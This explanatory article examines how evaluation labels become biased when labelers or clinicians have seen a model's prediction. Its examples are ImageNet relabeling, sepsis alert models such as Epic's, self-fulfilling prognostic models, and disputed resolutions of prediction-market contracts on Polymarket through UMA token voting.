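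Assuming that both missed disease in 1% of the agreed negatives may be too pessimistic. After the correction, the graders had caught about 92% of the diseased eyes that the model caught. If they also caught 92% of those it missed, only about 280 diseased photographs, or 0.04% of the agreed negatives, would have been missed by both, and the sensitivity would be 91.5%. But early or faint disease is probably harder for both to detect, in which case the true sensitivity is lower, by an amount that can't be determined from the published data.

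### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have used it for over a decade to compare image classifiers. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), its original annotators saw one proposed label for each photograph and confirmed or rejected it, rather than choosing a category themselves. The proposed label usually came from the search query that retrieved the photograph, not from a model under evaluation. An annotator who accepts a plausible label may still never consider a better one. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier".

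Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. The gains of recent models were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from matching quirks in the original labels. The raters chose among categories taken from the predictions of a group of models, so they could still miss an object that none of the models had predicted.

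Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough correction so far. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set from scratch, including the images where a model and the original label agreed. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The new labels are still confirmed labels for some other models, because the annotators could see those models' anonymized suggestions. Volkov and colleagues admit that these may have influenced the annotators.

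GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% on the original labels to 77.6% on the new ones. EVA-02, the most accurate model on the original labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of the general rise comes from accepting any of several objects in a photograph as a correct answer. EVA-02 probably gained so little because it had learned ImageNet's labeling patterns in training, so it lost credit it had received for matching wrong labels about as often as it gained credit elsewhere.

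In a smaller check by the same group, annotators who had relabeled part of the set for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) looked again at difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with them. They accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. The annotators had clearly made mistakes, but a check limited to disagreements could not show how many mistakes they shared with GPT-4o.

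Ordinary classifiers share many errors with the original labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to count how often classifiers disagreed with wrong original labels. The median classifier disagreed with only 53% of the wrong labels, so reviewing its disagreements would miss nearly half of them. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, so a typical classifier agreed with a wrong label on about 5% of all examples. A perfect review of its disagreements would therefore overstate its accuracy by about 5 points.

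Guo also measured the effect of leaving agreements alone on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of photographs that an earlier model had failed to classify. Adding the corrected answers while still accepting the old labels raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Like a review of disagreements, this scoring can turn failures into successes but cannot turn successes into failures. When Guo accepted only categories that annotators had found in the photograph, the gain shrank to 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and was not statistically significant. Under this stricter scoring, 26% of the model's original errors became successes, but 13% of its original successes became errors. The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of photographs because the stricter one leaves out those that show none of the categories.

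### Re-checking a sample of the agreements

Reviewing some of the cases where model and label agree fixes this problem. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier, who suggested in 1998 that researchers apply the third test to a random sample of the cases where the first two tests agree. Each sampled case is then given a weight of one divided by the share sampled, so that the sample represents all the agreements.

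Suppose a model and its labels agree on 9,000 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers check all 1,000 disagreements and find the model right in 500. If they stop there, its accuracy appears to be 9,500/10,000 = 95%. Now they also check a random 450 of the agreements, one in 20, and find that model and label were both wrong in 25. These stand for 25 × 20 = 500 errors among all the agreements, so the estimate becomes

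(9,000 − 500 + 500) / 10,000 = 90%.

This takes 1,450 reviews instead of 10,000, but it adds sampling error. The 95% interval here is about 2 points either side of the estimate, and checking four times as many agreements would roughly halve that margin.

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers should sample agreed positives and agreed negatives separately. If the condition is rare, the agreed negatives need the most attention, because there are many of them and a few missed cases can change the result. In the retinopathy evaluation, reading another 2,000 agreed negatives would have been enough to distinguish the two scenarios above. Reviewers would expect about 20 missed cases if the shared error rate was 1%, and about one if it was 0.04%.

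The method still relies on the reviewer being right. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about a third test that makes the same kinds of errors as the new test, and the same concern applies to a reviewer who can see the model's answer. Mixing the sampled agreements with the disagreements in random order also helps, because a reviewer who sees the original label and knows that every case is disputed can infer the model's answer to any yes-or-no question.

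## Alerts that trigger the tests and treatments later counted as the outcome

Hospitals often score predictive models against labels that a program derives from the orders, doses and test results in the patient's record. No person assigns these labels, so no labeler can anchor on the prediction, but the clinicians who placed the orders may have seen it.

The best-studied example is sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early antibiotics can save a patient's life, so hundreds of US hospitals run software that alerts staff to patients at risk.

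### How a program labels sepsis

Researchers commonly use a definition called Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to hospital records by looking for two things:

1. Suspected infection. A clinician orders a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient gets at least two doses of antibiotics. The first dose must come between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
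2. Organ dysfunction. The patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for failing lungs, kidneys, liver and other organs, changes by at least two points from its baseline for that stay. This must happen between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

The label becomes positive the first time a patient meets both conditions, even if the culture grows no bacteria. An infected patient who never gets antibiotics keeps a negative label, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis misses such cases.

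Suppose a woman recovering from a hip operation becomes dehydrated, so her blood pressure drops and her kidneys work less well. A sepsis alert appears. Her doctor doubts it but orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics as a precaution, then stops them two days later because the culture has grown nothing. She has met both conditions, so the program labels her septic and the alert counts as correct. Without the alert, the doctor would have given her only fluids, and the same prediction would have counted as a false alarm.

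This is the evidence route, because the program treats the orders as evidence of infection. The second condition can also depend on orders, because the SOFA score uses blood tests of kidney and liver function, and researchers often assume that a test nobody ordered would have been normal.

### A worthless model that appears to work

Suppose 1,000 patients have organ dysfunction, so the label depends only on whether a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. Without alerts, clinicians order both for 20% of patients. A model flags 200 of them at random. When clinicians see the alerts, they order both for 40% of the flagged patients.

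| | Labeled septic among 200 flagged | Labeled septic among 800 others | Overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts hidden | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 20% | 0.50 |
| Alerts shown | 80 (40%) | 160 (20%) | 24% | 0.59 |
| Alerts shown, fewer orders for the others | 80 (40%) | 120 (15%) | 20% | 0.63 |

In the second row, the model appears to have found a group with twice the risk of everyone else. The rise in incidence from 20% to 24% might reveal the problem.

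In the third row it would not. Staff might take the absence of an alert as reassurance, or have less time for patients without one, and order cultures and antibiotics for only 15% of those patients. Incidence then returns to 20%, and the model looks even better than before.

### How much alerts change what clinicians order

The SCREEN randomized trial provides some of the best evidence on how clinicians respond to alerts. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, 45 hospital wards switched in random order from a masked sepsis alert to a visible one. The masked alert still ran in the background, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered the alert when clinicians could see it with those who triggered it when clinicians could not.

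*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), which covers 60,055 patients, reports that within 12 hours of a visible alert, patients were 1.30 times as likely to have a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and 2.17 times as likely to have an order for intravenous fluids. These figures show that clinicians responded to the alert, but not how many labels it would have changed, because neither order is part of the Sepsis-3 rule for suspected infection.

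Antibiotics are closer to the label. The review *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* describes an early warning system for patients outside intensive care. Clinicians escalated antibiotics for 36.0% of flagged patients when the system was in use and for 23.8% of flagged patients in a control group. The rate was about 1.5 times as high with the system in use, compared with twice as high in the worked example.

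The example's starting rate of 20% may also be a little high. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* replayed a model on stored records, so no clinician could have reacted to its alerts. Within 48 hours of the first simulated alert, 23.9% of flagged patients had a relevant culture and 13.2% received relevant anti-infective drugs, so at most 13.2% could have had both.

The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that departments with alerts were more likely to complete each element of the recommended sepsis care on time. This finding is harder to apply to labels, because clinicians might have placed the same orders a few hours later without the alert. In that case, the alert led to earlier care but did not increase the number of patients counted as septic.

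### The 2026 validation of Epic's second model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released its second sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Of these visits and stays, 3.3% met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

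The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, counting only scores from before the patient met the criteria. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients were septic. Epic's first model did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

Clinicians received alerts from the second model throughout the study, while the first ran silently. Wong and colleagues warn that the alerts may have changed when and how often clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, which could have biased the labels and inflated the model's accuracy. Excluding scores recorded after the patient met the criteria doesn't prevent this, because an alert comes before the orders it prompts.

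They offer two reasons for thinking the problem is limited. One is that the incidence of sepsis did not differ significantly from its historical level at any site. Each site had at least 1,345 septic encounters, so a rise of a fifth would probably have been noticeable. This result is useful evidence against the second row of the table, in which alerts only add labels, but not against the third row, in which alerts move orders from some patients to others.

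The other reason is that the hospitals were already using alerts from the first model and changed only the model that triggered them. Wong and colleagues argue that a replacement is less likely to alter clinicians' behavior than a new system. They may be right, but the historical incidence also came from a period with live alerts. If those alerts were already affecting the labels, incidence could stay the same while the new model gained the benefit that the old one had.

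Suppose two worthless models each flag 200 of the same 1,000 patients, independently of each other. Clinicians order the tests and treatments that count as a positive label for 40% of the patients flagged by the live model and 20% of the rest, so 24% of all patients get a positive label whichever model is live. After the hospital switches to the new model, patients it flags have a 40% chance of a positive label. Patients flagged by the old model, whose alerts clinicians no longer see, have a 24% chance, the same as patients overall. The new model appears useful and the old one useless, although neither contains any information about the patients.

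This makes the comparison between Epic's two models less reliable than it might appear from the new model's good results. Wong and colleagues say that running both models silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Still, biased labels are unlikely to explain most of the second model's accuracy. Even a doubling of orders gave the worthless model an AUROC of only about 0.6. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, well within the range that Wong and colleagues found. This shows that the model can score this well on labels it could not have influenced, but it doesn't measure the inflation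 at any of the four systems, because the hospitals and patients were different.

### Models that pick up clinicians' suspicion

A sepsis model can also look more useful than it is when clinicians influence the prediction rather than the reverse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the model uses the order as an input, and its score rises. The prediction may well be right, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Hiding the model's output from clinicians doesn't prevent this, because the model can still use their orders.

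*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this in Epic's first sepsis model, which used antibiotics as an input. The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and used a sepsis label that combined two official US definitions. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to plan treatment.

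| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The cutoff matters so much because clinicians usually act before the label becomes positive. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, they placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

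Other evidence suggests that the label comes late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model could therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still alert clinicians after the point when they would have recommended treatment.

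Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from having less data of every kind, not just less information about orders, because the predictions were made earlier in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied partly on clinicians' actions, but much of its decline might have happened to any model.

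The first model's alerts were live at Michigan, so they could have affected these labels too. Kamran and colleagues doubt that they did, because an earlier study at the same hospital had excluded hospitalizations that could generate alerts and found similar performance.

The second model's AUROC fell much less in the equivalent test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic had revised the model in response to earlier criticisms, including criticism of its use of antibiotics as an input.

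These small falls suggest that the model's predictions didn't simply reflect clinicians' suspicions, but the alerts could still have influenced the labels. If an alert prompted a blood culture, the prediction behind it came before the culture order. Moving the cutoff to the time of the order would therefore keep that prediction, and it would still count as correct if the culture led to a positive label.

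The silent evaluation by Dutta and colleagues avoids that difficulty, but its results are mixed. With the Sepsis-3 label, accuracy did not fall when they excluded predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which fits the culture and antibiotic results better than the lactate result.

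The lactate result is hard to interpret because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across thresholds, moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure tends to be higher when the condition is more common, so the remaining sample may have contained a larger share of septic patients. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an earlier cutoff changes both the mix of patients and how common the outcome is. The size of a fall in performance therefore doesn't measure how much the model depended on clinicians' judgment.

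The definition of sepsis also makes a considerable difference. Dutta and colleagues scored the same hidden predictions against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The evaluations of Epic's first and second models at Michigan used different definitions, which may explain some of the difference in their results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the first model alone.

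Clinicians' activity can be very informative on its own. Yang and colleagues describe models for about 42.9 million hospitalizations that used only administrative data and records of what care teams did. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. As Yang and colleagues point out, using an order already on file is legitimate, and it may help predict how a patient under treatment will fare. But it isn't evidence that the model can warn clinicians before they suspect a problem.

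### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Alerts can also change sepsis labels by changing whether sepsis occurs. If an alert prompts early antibiotics that stop an infection before it damages any organs, the alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts can also gain undeserved credit from patients who already have organ dysfunction. The net bias could therefore in principle be in either direction, although Wong and colleagues warn only of inflated accuracy.

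Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* that the more effective a model and the treatments it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They also cautioned that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model and its patient data, then simulated clinicians treating some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated. Some of those treatments prevented the predicted event. The AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions had not changed.

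Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 50 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Clinicians treat the flagged patients and prevent deterioration in 30 of those 50.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50/100 = 50% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 850/900 = 94% | 850/900 = 94% |

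The last row does not change because the alerts had no effect on unflagged patients. Ansari and colleagues show that the original PPV can be recovered if one knows how much the model changed the overall rate of events:

PPV without the model's influence = observed PPV − (change in event rate) / (share of patients flagged).

Here the event rate fell by 0.03, from 10% to 7%, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The formula correctly gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50.

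The change in the event rate is hard to know. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment's effect and from how many patients received the treatment before and after deployment. Estimating that effect from hospital records requires accounting for every factor that influenced both who got treated and how they fared, and nobody can confirm from the data that this has been done. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. If staff can look up the scores of unflagged patients, or neglect those patients because no alert appeared, the last row of the table would change too.

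In SCREEN, visible alerts appeared to save lives, with a 15% lower adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days in the group that had them. A model that predicted death in those wards would have seemed to overestimate the risk, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might have replaced it.

### When a pessimistic forecast leads to less treatment

The opposite happens when clinicians withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good forecast. Those patients have slow-growing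 tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

| | Slow-growing: survive | Fast-growing: survive | AUROC |
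|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumors get it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model now separates patients who survive from those who die better because the hospital's decisions have widened the gap between the two groups.

A rising AUROC doesn't always indicate harm, and a falling one may indicate benefit, as in the examples of successful treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the right interpretation depends on whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and on whether it now treats the patients with good forecasts or those with bad ones. Their results assume that the hospital previously followed one of those two policies, although real policies are usually more mixed, and that the model divides patients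 into only two groups. In the paper's simulations, though, the AUROC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 even when the treatment effect wasn't extreme.

Checking the model's *calibration* would reveal that something had changed in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, for instance, half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival do survive. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 50% chance, but only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a model calibrated on past data changes treatment decisions, it stays calibrated only if those changes don't affect patients' outcomes. A model that helps clinicians save lives should therefore become miscalibrated. Refitting the radiotherapy model to the new outcomes would restore its calibration, but it would then forecast 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, which would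 seem to justify withholding treatment.

One recommendation is to judge a model by whether patients do better when clinicians have access to it, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which clinicians get access. SCREEN did something similar by randomizing when each ward could see the alert.

The most extreme case is the withdrawal of life support. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may use reflexes, brain scans or recordings of brain activity to predict whether a patient in a coma will recover. If they predict a poor outcome, they may withdraw life support, and when the patient dies, the prediction is counted as correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this general pattern a positive feedback loop, in which acting on a prognosis reinforces it.

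Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, ten of whom would recover if they stayed on life support. Doctors cannot tell which ten, and they withdraw life support from 90 of the 100. On average, only one patient recovers, so the test appears to be right 99% of the time instead of 90%. If doctors withdrew life support from all 100, every prediction would appear to be right, even if it had been made by a coin toss.

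Hiding the test result from the doctors and family members who decide about life support can reduce this bias. They will still rely on other signs, such as the patient's reflexes, and those signs may often be wrong about the same patients as the hidden test. If those signs lead doctors to withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered, and the hidden test also predicted a poor outcome, the test's mistake will still look like a correct prediction.

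Studying patients whose doctors do not withdraw life support avoids this problem, as long as a pessimistic forecast doesn't reduce treatment in other ways, such as leaving a new infection untreated. Some patients will also die of other causes before they have had time to wake up, so it can be unclear whether a pessimistic forecast about their brain recovery was right.

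## People who settle forecasting questions and prediction markets

A forecasting question gets its label at *resolution*, when an employee, a panel, a vote or a program decides how the question came out. The forecasts have usually been public for weeks or months by then, so labels from people who haven't seen them are probably rare.

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance, so the price is a forecast. The resolver decides whether the event happened, which determines both the forecast's score and who gets paid.

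### Why resolution takes judgment

Some questions require no judgment to settle. Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, offers contracts on whether bitcoin's price will rise over a particular hour. A program settles them by comparing two readings from the same price feed.

Questions about politics or business are usually harder to settle, often because of their wording. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the bet needed an arbiter, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*.

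Naming a source in advance does not always prevent a dispute. One Polymarket contract concerns activity in the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor, and its rules rely on the wallets that the company Arkham attributes to him. Traders still challenged two proposed "Yes" answers, and the contract was in final review on December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

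Events can also happen in ways the question's author didn't anticipate. For example, a company might do something before the deadline but disclose it only afterward. Resolvers can apply the wording literally in such cases, but a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observes that the official resolution on the forecasting site Metaculus sometimes differs from a fairly clear answer because of what most people consider a technicality.

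### Who decides on three platforms

Metaculus users make forecasts to build a track record, and the site's staff resolve the questions. Metaculus's competition rules give it sole discretion over the final resolution of every question. A 2024 version of its guide for authors, *Question Writing*, stated that staff would normally reject any question likely to take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A resolver with so little time might treat a community forecast of 99% as a reason to stop checking the evidence.

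Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange itself determines each outcome, using the contract's rules and data from a source named in the contract. This takes from one hour to more than twelve. Contract terms let Kalshi open a review of an outcome at its sole discretion.

Polymarket leaves most of its decisions to users of UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed facts. Polymarket's documentation describes these steps:

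1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. The proposer loses the bond if the answer is wrong or premature.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal. If another user disputes that one too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
4. People submit evidence and arguments in UMA's chat channels for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

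Users dispute only about 1.5% of proposals to UMA, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Most labels therefore come from one person's proposal that nobody disputed. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the challenges arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. A newer version of the system, described in OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, lets administrators restrict who may make proposals.

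When a question does reach a vote, each token counts as one vote. UMA keeps votes secret for the first 24 hours, and voters reveal them over the next 24. For a result, UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Otherwise the vote goes to another round. UMA defines the correct answer as the one the majority chose, so there is no independent check on the result, a weakness that Liu and colleagues emphasize.

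### Information, focal points and personal stakes

The price can give a resolver information about the event. Suppose a resolver has found no report that two countries signed a minor treaty, but the contract trades at 97 cents. Some traders may have read a local announcement, so the resolver has good reason to search longer. Of the three influences, only information can make the label more accurate.

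The market price is less reliable evidence than it looks, because trading continues during the vote. Dina (2026) points out in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the price then reflects what traders expect the voters to decide. A price of 97 cents might mean that traders know about a signing ceremony, or only that they expect a "Yes" vote. A voter who takes the price as evidence of a ceremony may be relying on traders' guesses about how she will vote.

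The price can also be a *focal point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Economists call this a Schelling point, and UMA's *DVM 2.0* uses that term for its voting system. The survey *SoK* (2025) explains that token voters have an incentive to agree with the majority whether or not it is right. The system often works anyway because the truth is usually the most obvious answer to settle on.

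UMA's voting rules could lead a voter to follow the market price instead of the evidence. A voter who sides with the minority, or misses the vote, loses 0.1% of her stake, which UMA distributes among the majority. Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and the majority holds five times as many tokens as the minority. She loses 10 tokens if she votes with the minority and gains 2 if she votes with the majority. She has read the evidence and is 80% sure that the right answer is "No", but the contract trades at 95 cents, so she thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will vote "Yes".

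| Her vote | Majority votes "Yes" (90%) | Majority votes "No" (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +2 | −10 | +0.8 tokens |
| "No" | −10 | +2 | −8.8 tokens |

She does better by voting "Yes", and her 80% confidence in "No" doesn't affect the calculation. If the contract had traded at 5 cents and she had expected a "No" majority, she would have done better by voting "No". Her vote depends on the price even though the evidence is the same, so q(p) rises with p.

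Secret voting might strengthen this effect. Voters can't copy one another in the first round, but they can all still see the price, so they can easily use it to predict how the others will vote. The penalty is small, though, compared with the staking rewards UMA advertises, which are about 17% a year, or 1,700 tokens for this voter. She can easily afford to vote for what she believes.

A resolver's personal stake in the outcome can be a much stronger incentive than the penalty for voting with the minority. Suppose a voter has staked a million tokens worth $1 each and also holds 500,000 "Yes" contracts. Voting with the minority would cost her $1,000, while a "Yes" resolution would pay her $500,000. This matters mainly for large token holders, whose votes can change the result.

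A personal stake can push the label away from the forecast as well as toward it. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who waits until the true answer is clear, buys contracts on the losing side for almost nothing and then manipulates the vote. At 2 cents each, a million "Yes" contracts cost $20,000 and pay $1 million if the attack succeeds. A false "Yes" becomes more profitable as the price falls. A successful attack would give the market a terrible score even though it had forecast the event correctly.

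### Disputes in 2025

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April, in a contract with about $7 million in trading. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed settling the contract as "Yes". Another user challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters accepted it.

*SoK* links this case to voters' fear of opposing large token holders who visibly back a wrong answer early. It also reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. This is evidence that voting power was concentrated, and perhaps that the largest voters gave others an answer to coordinate on, but it does not show that anyone voted "Yes" because of the price.

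The second case depended on the meaning of "suit". Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one in public between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Users proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's voters chose "No", according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026).

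Trading on the question totaled $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Losing traders complained of centralized control and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. Reasonable people could disagree about the clothes, so the result alone is weak evidence that either the price or voters' interests improperly influenced it.

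### Disputes in 2026

By early June 2026, disputes had affected more than 1,150 Polymarket contracts that year, more than in all of 2025. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May, summarized by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that UMA.rocks, a group within the UMA community, removed a prominent member known as "Scout", who admitted to regularly voting on contracts in which he held positions. Lambur had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets were generally "treated with suspicion".

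One dispute in June was over whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, had sold any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1 it disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Nobody outside the company could confirm the sale before the deadline, and the contract's wording was unclear about whether that mattered. Trading volume on the contract had exceeded $60 million.

Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that confirmation after the deadline did not count. While the dispute awaited a vote, "Yes" traded at 12 cents. UMA's voters then chose "No". One trader lost $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The vote agreed with the price, but the bulletin could easily explain both, since traders and voters could all read it.

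The largest dispute came two weeks later. Traders had bet more than $345 million on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. The market would resolve "Yes" only if the agreement stated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signaled a lasting end to them, as quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

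The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations", but it also gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. One contract had a June 15 deadline, but President Trump did not sign until June 17. Its rules also accepted public confirmation by both governments that they had signed, and traders disagreed about whether earlier statements from Washington and Tehran met that condition.

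UMA's voters chose "Yes". Losing bettors threatened to sue, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. One of them, Omer Aganihu, calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and all voted "Yes". He also linked at least three wallets that voted "Yes" to bets on "Yes". His figures deserve some caution because he lost money on the contract.

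Even if they are right, the seven largest voters may not have changed which answer won. The Block reported partway through the vote that more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes". If that figure held to the end, about 98% of the voting power outside the seven also went to "Yes". The other voters may have found the memorandum convincing, or they may have expected a "Yes" majority and joined it. Either would likely produce a near-unanimous vote.

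An older dispute comes closer to showing that the price influenced the vote, but it is still inconclusive. In 2024, traders bet on whether Barron Trump had been involved in launching a cryptocurrency token called DJT. Most bettors doubted it, and UMA's voters sided with them. Polymarket questioned the result, according to DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*. The voters might have followed the price, but they might also have read the same limited evidence as the bettors and reached the same conclusion.

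The published accounts of these disputes therefore give reasonable evidence that some voters had a stake in the outcome, but little or no evidence that the market price changed votes. Researchers could test whether it does by giving resolvers the same evidence but showing them different prices.

### Pressure on sources

Bettors can affect how a question is resolved by influencing what the resolver reads. In Polymarket disputes, they can do this openly by submitting evidence during the debate before the vote. Those with the most money at stake have the most reason to search for documents that support their side, so the record that voters see may be lopsided even if every document in it is genuine.

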